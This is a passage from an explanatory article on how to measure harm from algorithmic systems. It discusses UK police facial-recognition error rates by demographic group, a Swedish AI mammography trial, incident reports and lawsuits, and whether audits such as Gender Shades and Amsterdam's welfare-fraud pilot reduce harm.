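| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

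At a threshold of 0.90, the software made no false matches, so false matches did not differ by group. But it also missed more suspects, at rates that did differ by group. It found 98% of Asian volunteers, 91% of white volunteers and 87% of Black volunteers.

Suppose 10,000 of the monthly searches are for people whose photo is not in the database. At the test's overall rates, a threshold of 0.85 would produce 20 searches with a false match, 0.80 would produce 270, and 0.75 would produce 1,310. The real figures could well be higher, because the police database holds about 100 times as many photos as the test did, and each additional photo is another chance of a false match.

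News reports emphasised that false matches were almost 100 times as common for Black women as for white women at one setting. That ratio compares 9.9% with 0.1%, and the 0.1% probably comes from a single false match, so the true ratio could be very different. The 9.9% is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of roughly 5% to 15%, because the test included only 60 Black women. The finding that Black women fare much worse is still solid.

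These error rates don't show who is harmed. A false match affects the person in the database who resembles the suspect, not the unknown person in the photo, and who that is depends partly on whom the police search for. The National Physical Laboratory recalculated its results at a threshold of 0.70. When it searched for equal numbers from each group, 37% of the top false matches were Black women and 4% were white men. When it weighted the searches to resemble arrests, 9% were Black women and 29% were white men. White men are the largest group falsely matched in the weighted calculation, but they also make up about 69% of the arrests, while Black women make up about 1%.

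### The dispute over the threshold

*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, reports that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. A month later it reversed the decision because forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that returned a potential match had dropped from 56% to 14%.

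The forces were reasonably concerned, because a missed match can leave a violent offender free. But a potential match may be wrong. In the laboratory test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7% of correct matches, a much smaller drop than the police saw. Either many of the matches the police lost were false, or blurry CCTV images score much lower than the test's good photos even when the match is correct. To judge the trade-off, the police would need to know how many of the lost matches had led to the right person.

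The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to disclose the current threshold. But the Home Office said that, at the setting police use, the software finds the right person in more than 99% of searches when that person's photo is in the database. In the test, the software reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, where the differences between groups are largest.

The government's main defence is that people check every match. The Home Office says that results are intelligence, not evidence, and that a trained operator and an investigator must both review them. The laboratory did not test this step, but the police inspectorate later examined it. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article, the inspectorate found that some investigators did not know a match was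 only intelligence, and that some acted without enough further checks. It also found that, in a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on the results and took inappropriate action.

### A trial that measured outcomes

Researchers can test whether a product helps or harms people overall by randomly assigning them to be treated with or without it. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening…* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a Swedish trial that did this for breast cancer screening with about 106,000 women. In one group, AI helped radiologists read the scans and determined whether one or two radiologists read each scan. In the other group, two radiologists read each scan without AI.

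| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The last row is the kind of accuracy figure an audit might report, and AI clearly improved it without causing more false alarms. The middle row is closer to harm because it covers cancers that appeared between screenings, which screening failed to catch in time. AI support reduced these by 12%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial's main aim was to test whether AI support was no worse than standard reading on this outcome, and the results showed that it was no worse.

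Most of the gain in accuracy came from finding more cancers at screening rather than from fewer cancers appearing between screenings. If the number appearing between screenings had stayed at 93 in the AI group, the share found at screening would still have risen to 78.4%. Some of the extra cancers found may have been slow-growing and would never have caused harm, in which case finding them earlier exposed women to unnecessary treatment. The trial cannot yet show how many women benefited, although its evidence is far better than that for most AI products.

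Unlike an audit, a trial can show what would have happened without the product. Because the two groups were alike apart from the AI, any difference beyond chance came from the AI and how radiologists used it. An audit of the same software on stored scans could have measured its accuracy but not how radiologists responded to it. But a trial measures only an average effect unless its designers plan to compare groups. A product could reduce harm overall while increasing it for a minority too small to analyze separately.

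Trials of rare harms are very expensive because they need so many participants. By the sample-size formula used for selection rates, reliably detecting a 12% fall in cancers between screenings would take about 600,000 women per group, 11 times as many as this trial had. Outcomes that take a long time to appear are a problem for both trials and monitoring. Some trials would also be unethical, such as one that randomly assigned citizens to a face search that the police expect to be wrong more often for them.

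In many other cases, though, organisations could run a trial but don't think of it. Amsterdam could have randomly assigned half of its incoming applications to the model and half to caseworkers, then had the same investigators judge both sets. Police forces could have raised the threshold in some areas before others and compared how many cases they solved and how many innocent people they questioned.

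### Incident reports, complaints and lawsuits

Where no one runs a trial, people often look for harm in incident databases, which collect reports of AI failures. The AI Incident Database lists the police face search as *Incident 1305*. The entry records the disparity found in the government's test and does not count anyone harmed. Adding up entries in such a database would therefore mix test results with cases of harm.

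Reports of harm are incomplete. By November 2025, police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, according to Wilding and Boffey. Forces had made more than half a million searches between 2018 and 2024. If every wrongful arrest came to light, the upper limit on the rate of wrongful arrests would be about six per million searches, using the rule of 3 ÷ n. If only one in ten came to light, the limit would be about 60 per million, or 30 arrests in half a million searches. The count also leaves out an unknown number of people whom police questioned but did not arrest.

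Like some job applicants in New York, people questioned over a false match may not know that software was involved. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners (APCC, 2025), which represents the elected officials who oversee police forces in England and Wales, said there was no evidence of harm to any individual but that this was "more by luck than design".

Lawsuits provide better detail. Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime activist, sued London's Metropolitan Police after its live face recognition cameras wrongly identified him. He says officers detained him for 30 minutes until he proved his identity. Live face recognition scans passers-by and is a different product from the database search. The case shows each step from the system's output to its effect on one person. But suing takes money, time and evidence, so people who sue are not typical of the people harmed.

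The largest counts of victims have come from scandals that had already run for years. In the childcare benefits scandal, the Dutch government used an algorithm to create risk profiles and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years. Michigan falsely accused 40,000 people of unemployment fraud. These cases show that harm can reach tens of thousands of people, but we can't use them to estimate a rate for other products because nobody compiles a matching list of the systems that caused no scandal.

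Usage counts and random checks help operators monitor a product's performance, and would also make incident data more useful. Rao and colleagues report that practitioners have repeatedly called for guidance on incident monitoring and on field studies, which observe a product in real use.

### Whether audits reduce harm

The best-known evidence that audits change products comes from *Gender Shades*, in which Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested commercial software that classifies a person's gender from a photo. The software misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but many darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* and added two companies the first audit had not named.

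| Company | Error for darker-skinned women, first audit | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies named in the first audit greatly reduced their error rates, while Amazon and Kairos, which were tested only in the follow-up, had error rates like those of the original three before the audit. This is good evidence that public criticism prompted the companies to act. The evidence would be stronger if the first audit had also measured Amazon and Kairos, since they might have been improving too. The improvement may also be partly specific to the test, because the follow-up used the same set of faces.

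Lower error rates don't necessarily mean less harm. A wrong guess about gender seldom decides anything important by itself, and the arrests that people fear come from face matching, a different task. Greater accuracy may also lead more customers, including police forces, to buy the software. In 2022, Microsoft announced that it would retire the feature that guessed gender, eliminating that source of error.

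Later cases show that audits can change what an organisation does, though often slowly. Amsterdam stopped its pilot. Rotterdam suspended a similar system after journalists found bias in it. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, reports in *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) that Essex Police paused live face recognition after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks.

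The national face search took much longer. The Home Office received early test findings in March 2024, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2026). The regulator, the ICO, learned of the bias only in late November 2025, and its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called the delay disappointing. In November 2026, the inspectorate found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

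The audit helped the government choose a replacement. In a laboratory test, Idemia's algorithm found every correct match and made no false ones for any group over a range of thresholds, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) also announces an independent watchdog. If the police adopt the new algorithm and set the threshold sensibly, fewer innocent people should come under suspicion, although the algorithm may still make errors on CCTV images that it didn't make in the laboratory.

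In all of these cases, the outcomes counted were changes to products or policies. To show that audits reduce harm, someone would have to count the harm before and after an audit and compare it with places that had no audit. According to another ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament, the government did ask the inspectorate to look for wrongful arrests, which is a start on measuring harm. A check can also fail to prevent the problem it targets. Pymetrics tested its models against the four-fifths rule, and adverse impact still appeared among real applicants.

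### The argument over imperfect measures

Supporters of auditing can say that a measure doesn't need to forecast the amount of harm to be useful, because waiting for proof of harm means waiting until people are hurt. The Dutch parents spent years fighting false accusations. Comparing error rates between groups would not have predicted their debts, but it could have given officials a reason to stop much earlier. Similarly, if a setting falsely matches 38.5% of Black women and 3.2% of white women, the police have enough reason to change it before anyone counts the arrests.

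Testing software can also reveal problems in the process it replaces. Amsterdam discovered its caseworkers' bias only because it was testing a model. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked the journalists why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias the city had made no systematic attempt to correct.

Critics argue that a good audit result can help a harmful product get adopted. Before the pilot, Amsterdam's internal data protection officer and the consultancy Deloitte had approved Smart Check. In the Dutch Algorithm Register, the city listed equal treatment among the advantages and told residents that it had analysed the model for bias, but the analysis had not compared parents with other applicants. In its own tests, Lighthouse found that parents were more likely to be wrongly flagged, and that the correction for nationality had widened the gap.

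Fairness researcher Hilde Weerts argues in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that people can only really determine discrimination once it has occurred. If she is right, no test before release can justify telling the public that a product is fair.

Testing for bias can also distract from the question of whether to use the product. Amsterdam's Participation Council, which includes welfare recipients, told the city in 2022 to abandon the experiment because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and screening everyone was disproportionate. The city reduced the number of variables and went ahead. Bias testing could not have resolved the council's objection, because applicants would all still be under suspicion even if the model treated every group equally.

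Supporters of audits are right that a large disparity in a sound test is a reason to act, even if nobody has yet traced it to a victim. But a small disparity shows only that the auditor found no large gap for the groups, measure and conditions tested, so the critics are right about passing results. After a good test result, Amsterdam's officials went ahead only with a limited pilot and checked its live performance against stated aims. They stopped after about 1,600 applications, when the live figures contradicted the test.
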